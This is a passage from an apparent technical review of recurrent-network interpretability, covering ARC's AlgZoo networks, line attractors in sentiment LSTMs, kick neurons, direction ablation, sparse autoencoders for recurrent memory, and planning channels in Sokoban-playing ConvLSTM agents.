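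How much this weakens a claim based on selectivity alone depends on what the unit is selective for. An untrained LSTM could easily contain a unit that responds to quotation marks, since they are part of its current input. But it is very unlikely to contain one that stays on throughout a long quotation, because with small random weights and no bias, the forget gates are close to 0.5, and only about a thousandth of a stored value is left after ten steps. Karpathy and colleagues found a quotation unit that held its value for some 230 characters, an ability that must come from training.

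## What explains the network when single units do not?

When no single unit accounts for a behaviour, the explanation may involve a few units that jointly compute something, or a direction along which the activity of many units varies together. Researchers have described several recurrent networks in these terms, sometimes very accurately, but have tested few of the descriptions by intervention. A network of only 16 units shows that access to every weight doesn't guarantee an explanation.

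### A network with ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.5, 2.0, 1.2, 0.3, the right answer is the third position. These networks are simpler than LSTMs, with no gates and no biases:

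h_0 = 0

h_(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)

scores = W_oh h_n

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network takes in one number per step. After the last of the n numbers, it uses the output weights W_oh to score every position and outputs the one with the highest score.

The smallest of these networks that ARC analysed has two units and takes in two numbers, so the second-largest number is the smaller one. It has two input weights, four recurrent weights and four output weights. Its error rate is about 1 in 13,000.

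ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow. The input weights are +1 for the first unit and −1 for the second. Each unit has a recurrent weight of −1 from itself and +1 from the other. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the units hold (3, 0) after the first number. After the second, the first unit holds −3 + 0 + 5 = 2, and the second computes 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. In general, the first unit ends up with the amount, if any, by which the second number exceeds the first, and the second unit with the amount by which the first exceeds the second. The first position's score is the first unit minus the second, here 2, and the second position's score is the opposite, −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

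The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which units are active. When x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal, which happens for about one pair in 2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000 and matches the measured error rate.

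ARC counts this calculation as an explanation because it estimates the network's performance from its weights instead of from test examples. ARC judges such estimates in two ways. The first compares their error with the error from testing the network on random examples, using the same amount of compute. The second, surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts in the explanation are and how surprising the network's accuracy still is once those facts are known. ARC considers this a "full understanding" of the network if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

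For the two-unit network, ARC checked the signs of ten weights and whether four of them were larger than 1 in absolute value (14 bits). It then compared a₀ with a₁ in four regions where one is clearly larger (4 bits) and confirmed that they nearly match in two others (about 22 bits), for a total of about 40 bits. ARC finds it plausible that training had to supply about as many bits, but does not calculate that number separately, so the claim of full understanding is somewhat loose even for this network.

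The next network has four units and 32 weights, takes in three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of random testing by exploiting approximate symmetries between the network's weights. ARC believes it more or less understands this network.

### Five units out of sixteen

The network that ARC has not managed to explain has 16 units and takes ten numbers as input. It has 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time on numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The number of combinations of active and inactive units grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them all is no longer feasible. ARC therefore looked for units that receive strong connections from only a few others.

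Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. If a is the activity of unit 2 and b that of unit 4, their weights are approximately:

a_new = ReLU(a + b)

b_new = ReLU(x − a − b)

ReLU never returns a negative number, so a + b is never negative and a_new is a + b. Let s be this sum. After the next input x, the new sum is s + ReLU(x − s), which is x if x is larger than s and s otherwise. Since the sum starts at 0, it is always the largest number so far, or 0 if none has been positive. Unit 2 takes over the old sum at every step, so it holds the maximum before the latest input. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised the maximum.

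Three more units build on these two:

- Unit 7 computes ReLU(a + b − x), the amount by which the latest input falls short of the maximum.
- Unit 6 computes ReLU(a − x), which is the same shortfall if the second most recent number is left out.
- Unit 1 adds units 2, 4 and 6, then subtracts unit 7 and the latest input. The result is the shortfall with the third most recent number left out.

The table follows the five units through the sequence 0.5, 2.0, 1.2, 0.3, treating the approximate weights as exact.

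| Latest input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. In the last row, leaving out 1.2 changes nothing, since units 6 and 7 have the same value. Leaving out 2.0 reduces the shortfall from 1.7 to 0.9, so 2.0 was the largest number. Adding the latest input, 0.3, to 0.9 gives 1.2, the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. It has 22 units that compute ten maxima, each leaving out a different number.

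None of these readable units alone represents the most useful quantity, the current maximum. It is the sum of units 2 and 4, so a search for a single "maximum unit" would find unit 2, which lags one step behind.

Most of the other eleven units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to units in the hand-built network. The approximations also become less accurate for units that depend on many others. Above all, ARC could not use what it had learned to estimate the network's accuracy well, so the explanation falls short by both of its standards.

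Random testing is hard to beat for estimating the accuracy of such a small network. Running the network on a thousand random sequences takes about 2.9 million multiplications and estimates its accuracy with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. ARC says that matching this by reasoning from the weights would be a major research breakthrough. Since one estimate could be right by luck, ARC proposes testing a method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that beats random testing by passing an approximate probability distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. But this method works for wide feedforward networks with random weights, and ARC is still trying to extend it to trained ones.

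ARC's standard is far stricter than the ones used so far for single units. A researcher can know what unit 2 computes, and how, but still be unable to explain why the whole network is right 95.3% of the time. The five units are among the better explained by the three levels of claim in the first section, because their approximate mechanisms follow from their weights.

### Several units at once

Readers continued the analysis of the 16-unit network in the comments on *AlgZoo*. Their work is informal and unreviewed, but it provides an example of a joint description. One reader treated units 1, 6, 7 and 8 as a group and found that the recurrent input to each is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. This formula accounted for about 99% of the variation, but about 95% in some subsets.

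Another reader, Keane, found that almost every ablation sharply reduces the network's accuracy, so ablation does little to distinguish the units. Keane instead grouped them by behaviour and recurrent weights into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", and set units 2, 4 and 9 apart as special cases. Setting all inputs except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%, which suggests that interference from the other eight numbers causes the network's errors.

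Keane then explained the network's answer through the activity of the whole layer rather than single units. This activity moves along a spiral as the steps pass, and the output weights convert its angle on the spiral into a position in the sequence. A second component, about a quarter as large, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Three directions accounted for 94–98% of the variation in the scores when the largest number came before the second-largest, and a single direction accounted for 87–93% when it came after.

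A description with three directions is much simpler than one with sixteen densely connected units. It still does not meet ARC's standard, because Keane observed many of these regularities in the network's activity instead of deriving them from the weights, as an estimate of the accuracy would require.

### The layer's activity as a moving point

Keane's spiral is a description in state space, which has one axis for every number that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. The state of a whole layer is therefore a single point. For an LSTM layer with 50 units, the space has 100 axes, one for each unit's c and one for each unit's h. Every step moves the point, and the question is what determines its path.

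A fixed point is a state that doesn't change as long as the input stays the same. If F computes the next state from the current state and the input x, a fixed point h* satisfies h* = F(h*, x). It is stable if the network returns to it after a small disturbance. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) points out that stable fixed points suit tasks in which a network must hold an output steady. A network with two stable fixed points can store the answer to a yes-or-no question.

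Storing a quantity that varies continuously, such as how favourable a review has been so far, takes a line attractor. This is a line, or a curve, made up of fixed points. If something pushes the state off the line, it returns to the line, but if something pushes it along the line, it stays where it is. For example, suppose two units follow these rules:

a_new = 0.75a + 0.25b

b_new = 0.25a + 0.75b

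Every state with a = b is a fixed point. If an input raises a from 0 to 0.4, the state goes from (0.4, 0) to (0.3, 0.1), then to (0.25, 0.15), and approaches (0.2, 0.2). The difference between the units halves at every step, but their sum stays at 0.4, so the sum stores the input even though neither unit keeps its starting value. A later input that lowers b by 0.4 brings the sum back to 0. Such a network can add up evidence for and against something, but a researcher who looks at one unit at a time will see the total only imprecisely.

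Gates make it easier for an LSTM to keep a quantity on a single unit, but it can still spread a quantity over many units in this way.

Researchers find fixed points with a method that *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) traces to Sussillo and Barak. They start from a state that the network visits, measure how far one step would move it, and use gradients to adjust the state until a step hardly moves it. Near a fixed point, they can approximate the network as linear, so that each step multiplies the displacement from the fixed point along certain directions by a factor λ. This factor sets how quickly the displacement along a direction decays, as the forget gate does for the value stored in a single unit. A factor of 0.99 shrinks a displacement to about 37% after 100 steps, and 0.999 does so after 1,000.

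### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this method to networks that classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They trained LSTMs, two simpler gated networks (the GRU and the UGRNN), and recurrent networks without gates. They trained each architecture on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

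In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state over 1,000 test reviews, even though the activity of single units looked extremely complicated. The states of an untrained LSTM varied along many more directions.

The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The curve lined up with the weights that produce the final prediction, so the prediction was more favourable the closer the state was to the "amazing" end.

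A state on this curve also lasts long enough to be useful. A displacement along the slowest direction decayed with a time constant of about 1,000 words, and displacements along the next two directions decayed with time constants of about 100 words. After about 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review, about 84% of a displacement along the slowest direction would remain, compared with about 17% along the other two.

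The LSTM seems to count favourable and unfavourable words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in nearly every combination of architecture and dataset they tested, although the network without gates that they trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

The linear approximation around the nearest fixed point had an error of about 10% for a single step. These errors accumulated over a whole review, so a linearised version of the LSTM classified much less accurately than the original and is not an adequate substitute for it. However, a linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, which suggests that the simple mechanism is good enough for most reviews.

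Counting words also cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". The researchers suspect an additional mechanism for such phrases because the gated networks were a few percentage points more accurate than a classifier that ignores word order. Their results support this only for Yelp, where the LSTM's accuracy was 95.05% and the classifier's was 93.37%. On the Stanford sentences the gap was a third of a point, and on IMDB the LSTM was 1.6 points less accurate. On those two datasets, there may have been little to explain beyond word counting.

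The evidence for the line attractor is more than a correlation, since the researchers calculated from the trained network how a push to the state would persist. But they did not change the state in the middle of a real review and measure the effect on the verdict, which would be a good test. A push along the line, as large as the one from the word "great", should still affect the verdict 100 words later, while an equally large push in a direction that fades quickly should have no effect by then.

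Line attractors are still being studied. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes a network that tracks an agent's position along a track. When the agent's speed is set to zero, the fixed points before the reward zone form an approximate line, which lets the network hold its position estimate while the agent stands still. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* cites evidence that networks trained on the same task have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. This does not hold for every task, since networks trained on some of the tasks in earlier sections reached several distinct types of solution.

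### Orbits and the units that trigger a change

The fixed points a network has without input can also be a poor guide to what it does. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks with ReLU units to imitate hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few states that an observer cannot see, and each state has its own probabilities of producing each output. The networks received only random noise as input and had to turn it into outputs whose statistics matched those of the hidden Markov model.

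Without noise, the network's activity always settled at a single fixed point, rather than having a stable fixed point for each hidden state, as one might expect. With noise, it moved in one direction around a closed orbit, which grew as the noise became stronger. The activity moved slowly through some regions of the orbit, each with its own output probabilities, and quickly between them. Models with more connected pairs of states led to several orbits of the same basic kind.

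Torre and colleagues divided the state space according to how long the network took, on average, to change its most probable output. This took more than eight steps in the slow regions, two to eight in the adjacent "kick-zones", and under two in the transitions that followed. Different noise led to very different paths from the same starting point in a slow region. Once the activity had passed through a kick-zone, noise hardly affected it, and it moved on to the next slow region.

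They then looked for the units responsible in a network of 150 units that imitated a model with two states, and found two groups of three "kick neurons". The input to each was strongly negative in the slow regions, close to zero in the kick-zones and positive during transitions. A ReLU unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, so noise can switch a kick neuron on only in the kick-zones. To illustrate with invented numbers, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would lift an input of −0.2 above zero about a quarter of the time and an input of −2 practically never.

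The weights fit this account. The three neurons in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate noise. Each of these larger groups excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other.

When the researchers silenced the kick neurons, the activity stayed in its current slow region. Removing the noise that reached the kick neurons through the larger groups had the same effect. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the network overshoot the next slow region. Equivalent changes to the noise reaching neurons outside the larger groups left the switching intact, which is a good control for the role of the noise. The corresponding control for the kick neurons would be to silence other groups of three neurons.

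This study shows that explanations based on dynamics and on single units can work together. The map of state space showed where a change of state begins, which let the researchers identify six units whose inputs cross zero there. Without the map, these units would have looked like many others that are silent most of the time. But the study used networks without gates, and nobody has shown that LSTMs solve this task in the same way.

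### A strategy that no single unit seems to show

*LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task* (Stepanik, 2023) trained an LSTM with 50 units on games of rock, paper, scissors. The data came from an experiment in which 100 people each played six blocks of 40 rounds. They believed their opponent was another person, but it was a program that played at one of three levels of reasoning. At level 0 it chose its moves with fixed probabilities, at level 1 it chose the best response to a level-0 player, and at level 2 it chose the best response to a level-1 player. The program kept to one level throughout each block, apart from occasional random moves.

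The LSTM learned to predict the program's next move from the preceding rounds. Excluding the random moves, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. To test whether the LSTM represented the program's level, Stepanik trained a separate small neural network for each round to classify the level from the 50 hidden activations. These classifiers did no better than chance at the start of a block, but within a few rounds they identified the level correctly in over 99% of test cases.

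Individual plots of the 50 units showed no obvious order related to the levels. Stepanik concludes that the LSTM encodes the level in combinations of units. That may well be true, but the plots are weak evidence for it, because a unit that distinguishes level 1 from level 2 only after certain moves could easily look like noise. A better test would have been to train a classifier on each unit separately and compare the best of them with the classifier that uses all 50.

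The successful classifier may be working out the program's level itself, so its success doesn't prove that the LSTM does. The level can be worked out from the past moves of the program and the human player. If the LSTM's activity merely preserved a record of the recent rounds, a classifier with a hidden layer could learn to work out the level from that record. One control would be to train the same classifiers on an LSTM with random weights, and another would be to use linear classifiers, which can do less of the computation themselves.

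In another test, Stepanik joined the first half of one block to the second half of another, in which the program played at a different level. After a short period of uncertainty, the classifiers identified the new level, which shows that the LSTM's activity follows the evidence quickly. Since the test changed only the inputs and nobody changed the activations, it remains unknown whether the LSTM uses the level to predict the next move. Stepanik also cautions that the LSTM might distinguish separate strategies without representing them as levels of reasoning that build on one another.

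### Ablating a direction

A direction needs the same causal test as a single unit. To ablate it, a researcher removes the part of the activity that lies along it and leaves the rest unchanged. If d is a list of weights, one per unit, whose squares add up to 1, the calculation is:

h_new = h − (d · h) d

Suppose two units have activity h = (1, 2) and the direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). Then d · h = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and removing the component along d leaves (1 − 1.32, 2 − 1.76) = (−0.32, 0.24). Both units change, but the network retains any information at right angles to d. To set the component to its mean instead of zero, the researcher subtracts d · (h − m) times d, where m is the mean activity.

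In an LSTM, the effect of removing a direction depends on whether it is removed from the cell state c or the hidden state h. For a single unit, zeroing either one at every step has the same effect, but this is not true of directions, because each unit has its own output gate. For example, removing the sum of two units from their cell states might leave c = (1, −1). If their output gates are 1 and 0.5, their outputs are 0.76 and −0.38, which add up to 0.38, so the sum is back in the hidden state. Removing the sum from h instead keeps it out of everything that takes h as input, but leaves it in c.

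The researcher must next choose which direction to remove, and the weights of a linear probe can be a misleading guide. Suppose unit A outputs s + n, where s is the quantity of interest and n is unrelated noise, and unit B outputs only n. The best probe subtracts B from A, which gives s exactly. It therefore gives B as much weight as A, even though B by itself carries no information about s. After the probe's direction is removed, both units output n + s/2. A network that relies on unit A would still receive half of the signal, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use s.

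A safer choice here is the direction in which the average activity differs between values of s. In this example, only unit A's average depends on s, so that direction is unit A, and removing it leaves only noise. With several values of s, the averages may differ in more than one direction, and all of these directions must be removed. Even then, the remaining activity could still encode s in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can read.

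As with single units, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the direction, so an intervention is still necessary.

Researchers should compare the damage from removing a direction with the damage from removing others, as in the earlier example of function words and content words. Random directions can be too weak a control. If two or three directions hold 90% of the variation, as in the sentiment LSTM, a random direction in a layer of hundreds of units will contain almost none of it, so removing it will hardly change the activity. A fairer control changes the activity by the same amount in a different direction.

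A researcher could replace the level in the strategic-games LSTM instead of removing it. After a block at level 1, the researcher would set the component that distinguishes level 1 from level 2 to its usual value at level 2. If the LSTM uses the level, its prediction should change from a level-1 player's move to the move a level-2 player would make after the same rounds.

### Sparse autoencoders for recurrent memory

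Researchers can also learn a large set of directions with a sparse autoencoder, introduced in the previous section, instead of choosing them by hand. Most of this work concerns transformers, but some covers the recurrent networks in today's language models. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) applies the method to Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7, and cites earlier sparse autoencoders for Mamba and RWKV models. None of these models is an LSTM, but like LSTMs they have gates that control how much they forget.

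In Gated DeltaNet, each part of the memory that Young studied is a table of 16,384 numbers instead of a list with one value per unit. Every token adds a table of rank one. Young's autoencoder therefore learned features of the same form, called atoms, so that an atom can replace something the model would have written to memory.

To test the atoms, Young removed what the model wrote at one position, inserted the best-matching atom, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For comparison, Young also tried inserting nothing and inserting a random atom. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in a small language model, the matching atom preserved the predictions better than deletion did. Random atoms usually changed the predictions more than deletion did. This test is stricter than checking whether a feature can be described in words, because the atom has to preserve the model's predictions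 when inserted into the network.

A formula also predicted how adding an atom would change the score of a later word. It multiplies the forget gates between the addition and that word, the match between the atom and what the model looks up in its memory, and the match between the atom and the word's output weights. For the eight atoms tested, it typically accounted for 98% of the variation in the measured effects. The same product of forget gates determines how an LSTM's cell state affects its own later values.

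Other results are less encouraging. Deleting all the writes of the 222 atoms whose writes most resembled the model's own made its predictions worse by only 0.005 bits per token, which suggests that the model hardly needs these atoms for ordinary text. Random writes of the same size did about 42 times as much damage. In a larger model, replacing writes with atoms worked no better than chance.

The atoms also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. When Young retrained it with other seeds, the numbers of atoms of each type were similar, but fewer than 1% of the individual atoms had a close counterpart. The atoms to be explained can therefore change from one analysis to the next, whereas the units of the trained LSTM stay the same.

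## Does structure built into the architecture make units easier to interpret?

Built-in structure probably makes units easier to interpret, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing networks that differ only in structure. The best evidence comes from agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. Each hidden unit in their networks is linked to a position on the board, and researchers have labelled most of one such network and explained much of how it plans. Other designs remove nonlinearity, most of the weights or nearly all of the units. Each makes some part of the network easier to interpret but loses some performance or generality.

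### LSTM units laid out on a board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares inside a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Sokoban with convolutional LSTM (ConvLSTM) layers. The hidden units of a ConvLSTM layer form a stack of grids, called channels, each with one unit for each square of the board. With 32 channels and a 10 × 10 board, a layer has 3,200 units, each with its own cell state, hidden state and gates.

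Each unit receives input from every channel, but only from the 3 × 3 block of squares around its own position. Its weights form small tables called kernels, which all units in a channel share. The unit at the top left of channel 5 therefore does the same calculation as the one at the bottom right, but on input from different squares. The agent's three layers contain 9,600 units, but a researcher has only 96 channels to label.

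Sharing weights also lets the network have this many units with relatively few weights. Each layer has three inputs with 32 channels each: the encoded image, the output of another layer and its own previous output. A unit's three gates and candidate value therefore need 4 × 3 × 32 × 9 = 3,456 weights, and the whole layer needs 110,592, ignoring biases and a few extra inputs. An ordinary LSTM layer with as many units and inputs would need about 123 million.

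The channels start from random weights and have no assigned roles. Swapping two channels along with their weights doesn't change the result, just as with two units of a plain LSTM, but swapping two squares does, because each square has particular neighbours.

The best version of the agent overall runs its three layers three times before every move. Its training is "model-free", meaning it learns from rewards without a search algorithm or a built-in model of how moves change the board. It solved 99% of new levels in the easiest set. Forcing it to wait a few steps before its first move let it solve about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, so it seems to use the extra time to plan.

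### Reading the plan with probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an agent represents its future moves. They trained probes to predict two properties of each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either property can also have the value "never".

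A linear probe could predict both properties of a square from the 32 cell-state values at that square, far better than a probe given only the board. Adding the values of the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the cell-state probe, though it helped the board-only probe considerably. The agent therefore stores information about a square at that square, as the network's layout would suggest.

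To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent choose the long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the cell state along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The choice concerned the agent's own route in 200 levels and a box's route in another 200, with each set made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent solved by the long route, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

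| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most cases, but their success varied, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. There are only two routes, so anything that disturbs the short one may favour the long one. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing because random vectors almost never worked there.

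Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on an agent they had trained. They changed single steps of the agent's plan on difficult levels not designed for the test. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent followed the change in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box.

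The same kind of change to the agent's own direction worked in 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% with the more generous count, compared with over 90% in Bush and colleagues' levels. The two studies used different levels and edited the activity differently, and one changed a whole route while the other changed one step, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

### Channels that stand for a direction

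A probe combines many channels, so it doesn't show whether any single channel has a meaning. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of the 2024 agent by eye and found that many stand for movement in a single direction. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will at some point push a box on that square to the right.

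| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future movement of boxes in one direction | 20 |
| Future movement of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Future movement in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Locations, mainly of targets | 8 |
| No label found | 21 |

The researchers call the 59 channels in the first three rows "path channels". Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover roughly steps 10 to 50. This lets the agent plan for two boxes that have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first, and the second push then moves to a short-term channel.

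The layout didn't completely fix what each position refers to. A 3 × 3 kernel can copy values from a neighbouring square, so training can shift a whole channel relative to the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found shifts of up to two squares and had to correct them before they could read the channels. The network also feeds each channel's average and maximum over the whole board back to every square. Through this feedback, four of the next-action channels signal the same action at every square, so position carries no information in them.

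The researchers had labelled the channels by inspection, so they checked the labels by predicting each channel's activity from the contents of the board and the moves that followed. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.66 for the box channels, 0.51 for the agent channels, 0.48 for those that combine directions and 0.40 for the unlabelled ones. The method is linear and misses some of what a channel does, but the channels that combine directions scored only slightly higher than the unlabelled ones, which suggests that labelled and unlabelled channels are not sharply distinct.

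The ablation cleared the previous hidden state of a group of channels at each step, so the network had to recompute it from the current input and the other channels. Resetting the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while resetting the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Resetting random sets of 37 path channels, to match the size of the other group, lowered it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the memory that the agent needs, although the comparison does not control for how active the channels are.

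In another test, on 10,000 moves, the researchers edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels. They say the second figure is lower because the agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing the next-action channels worked in about 99% of cases, which is unsurprising because the final choice of action is read from them almost directly.

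For comparison, the paper gives the 2024 probes' more generous scores, 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. The single channels' advantage for boxes is within the margin of error, and the probes may have been tested on harder levels. But the single channels worked at least as well as a probe that combines all of them, which is good evidence that they are meaningful on their own.

Channels also take on the same roles in agents trained with other seeds. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four such agents and labelled each channel automatically by how well it predicted future movements. The new agents had 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels, compared with 31 and 7 in the original agent under the same method. These counts are approximate because the method agreed only moderately with the labels assigned by eye (F1 = 0.74).

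### How the kernels extend a plan

Because the channels have meanings, so do the kernels that connect them. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and the target is square 6, so the agent has to push the box right from squares 1 to 5. The image first activates the "box right" channel at square 1, where the box stands, and at square 5, next to the target. The channel's kernels then extend the plan from both ends:

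- A forward kernel passes activity one square to the right, because a push to the right moves the box there.
- A backward kernel passes activity one square to the left, because a box pushed right must have come from there.

After one application, squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 are active, and after the next, all five are. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets the plan turn. Their weights are smaller, so the plan continues straight where possible.

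The network stops the plan from extending onto the target's square and beyond by adding negative values at targets and obstacles. If a planned path runs into a wall, the same kernels spread the negative value back along the path, erasing it step by step until a different direction can take over. To test this, the researchers found moments when a planned step next to a negative square had lost more than half its strength, and made the negative value positive. This preserved the step in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones.

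When two routes compete, short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, zeroing the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent assigns values to alternative plans and compares them, though they had low confidence in this negative result. The later work shows that alternative plans do compete, but that length doesn't decide which one wins. The researchers started an agent with two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The agent completed both and took the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares, it took the shorter one. The agent usually takes short routes because they normally connect first.

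Understanding the kernels also suggested a fix. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because the activity faded along long paths. In a simplified example, if each square passes on 80% of its activity, only 3.5% is left after 15 squares. If the kernels are 1.2 times as strong, each square passes on 96%, and 54% is left. Multiplying the real kernels by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25. Larger factors could make the activity chaotic and leave the agent stuck on a wrong path.

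### What nobody has explained in the Sokoban agent

Twenty-one channels, more than a fifth of the total, have no label. The researchers describe them as not very useful, but the 10.5% drop in performance came from resetting them along with 16 others, so it doesn't show what the unlabelled channels contribute.

Two of the agent's behaviours also remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but nobody knows how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change which plan it chooses for no apparent reason. The account would also fail the test ARC applies to the small *AlgZoo* networks, because nobody can calculate from the weights how many levels the agent will solve.

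### Giving up nonlinearity

A network without tanh or gates can offer a different kind of readability. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a recurrent network that gives every possible input x its own table of weights W_x and list of biases b_x:

h_t = W_(x_t) h_(t−1) + b_(x_t)

A network that applied the same weights to every input would be too simple to predict text well. Switching between tables makes the network much more powerful, but each step is still only a multiplication and an addition. The hidden state is therefore an exact sum of contributions from all earlier inputs, plus one from the starting state. The contribution of the input at step s to the output scores at step t is:

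V W_(x_t) … W_(x_(s+1)) b_(x_s)

Here V contains the output weights. For example, suppose a single unit starts at 0 and reads the letters a, b, a. The letter a has weight 0.5 and bias 1, and b has weight 2 and bias −1. The unit's values are 1, then 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, then 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5. The first a contributes 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the final value, b contributes −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the last a contributes 1. These contributions add up to 1.5.

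An input's contribution can be computed without a gradient or baseline, and saturation cannot distort it. The contribution depends on later inputs but not on earlier ones. In one example, the network had processed "annual reve". The letters "reve" alone favoured r as the next letter, as in "reverse", but the contribution from "annual" changed the prediction to n, as in "revenue".

This makes each input's role readable, but not each unit's, because single units are arbitrary coordinates, as in the linear networks described earlier. Foerster and colleagues therefore chose coordinates that were easier to read. They trained a network of 35 units to count open brackets of two kinds, up to five of each, and to report the counts one step late. In the new coordinates, 12 values hold the current counts, 12 hold the previous ones, and the other 11 have no noticeable effect. Each of the first 12 has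 a simple meaning, such as "two square brackets are open", and an opening bracket shifts the active value one place along. The researchers could explain this network completely, but they had to find the readable coordinates themselves.

How much the built-in structure reduces performance depends on the task. The table shows the prediction error in bits (lower is better). The first three rows are for predicting single characters of Wikipedia text.

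| Task | Switched network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, up to 80,000 weights | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Wikipedia, up to 320,000 weights | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| Wikipedia, up to 1.28 million weights | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Wikipedia in pairs of characters, 1.3 million weights | 3.55 | 3.4 |
| A corpus of a billion words | 1.36 | 1.1 |

The switched network matched the LSTM only with a small alphabet and plenty of weights. It uses a separate table of weights for every possible input, and with 216 units each table has 46,656 weights. That is manageable for the 27 characters in the Wikipedia text, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words would require 2.3 billion weights. In this form the network also can't take continuous inputs, such as sensor readings.

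### Fewer weights and fewer units

Designers can also make a network sparse, so that each unit has only a few connections. They add a term to the training error that penalizes non-zero weights, delete the weights that end up close to zero, and check that the network still works. A unit with only two incoming weights can often be read as a logical rule.

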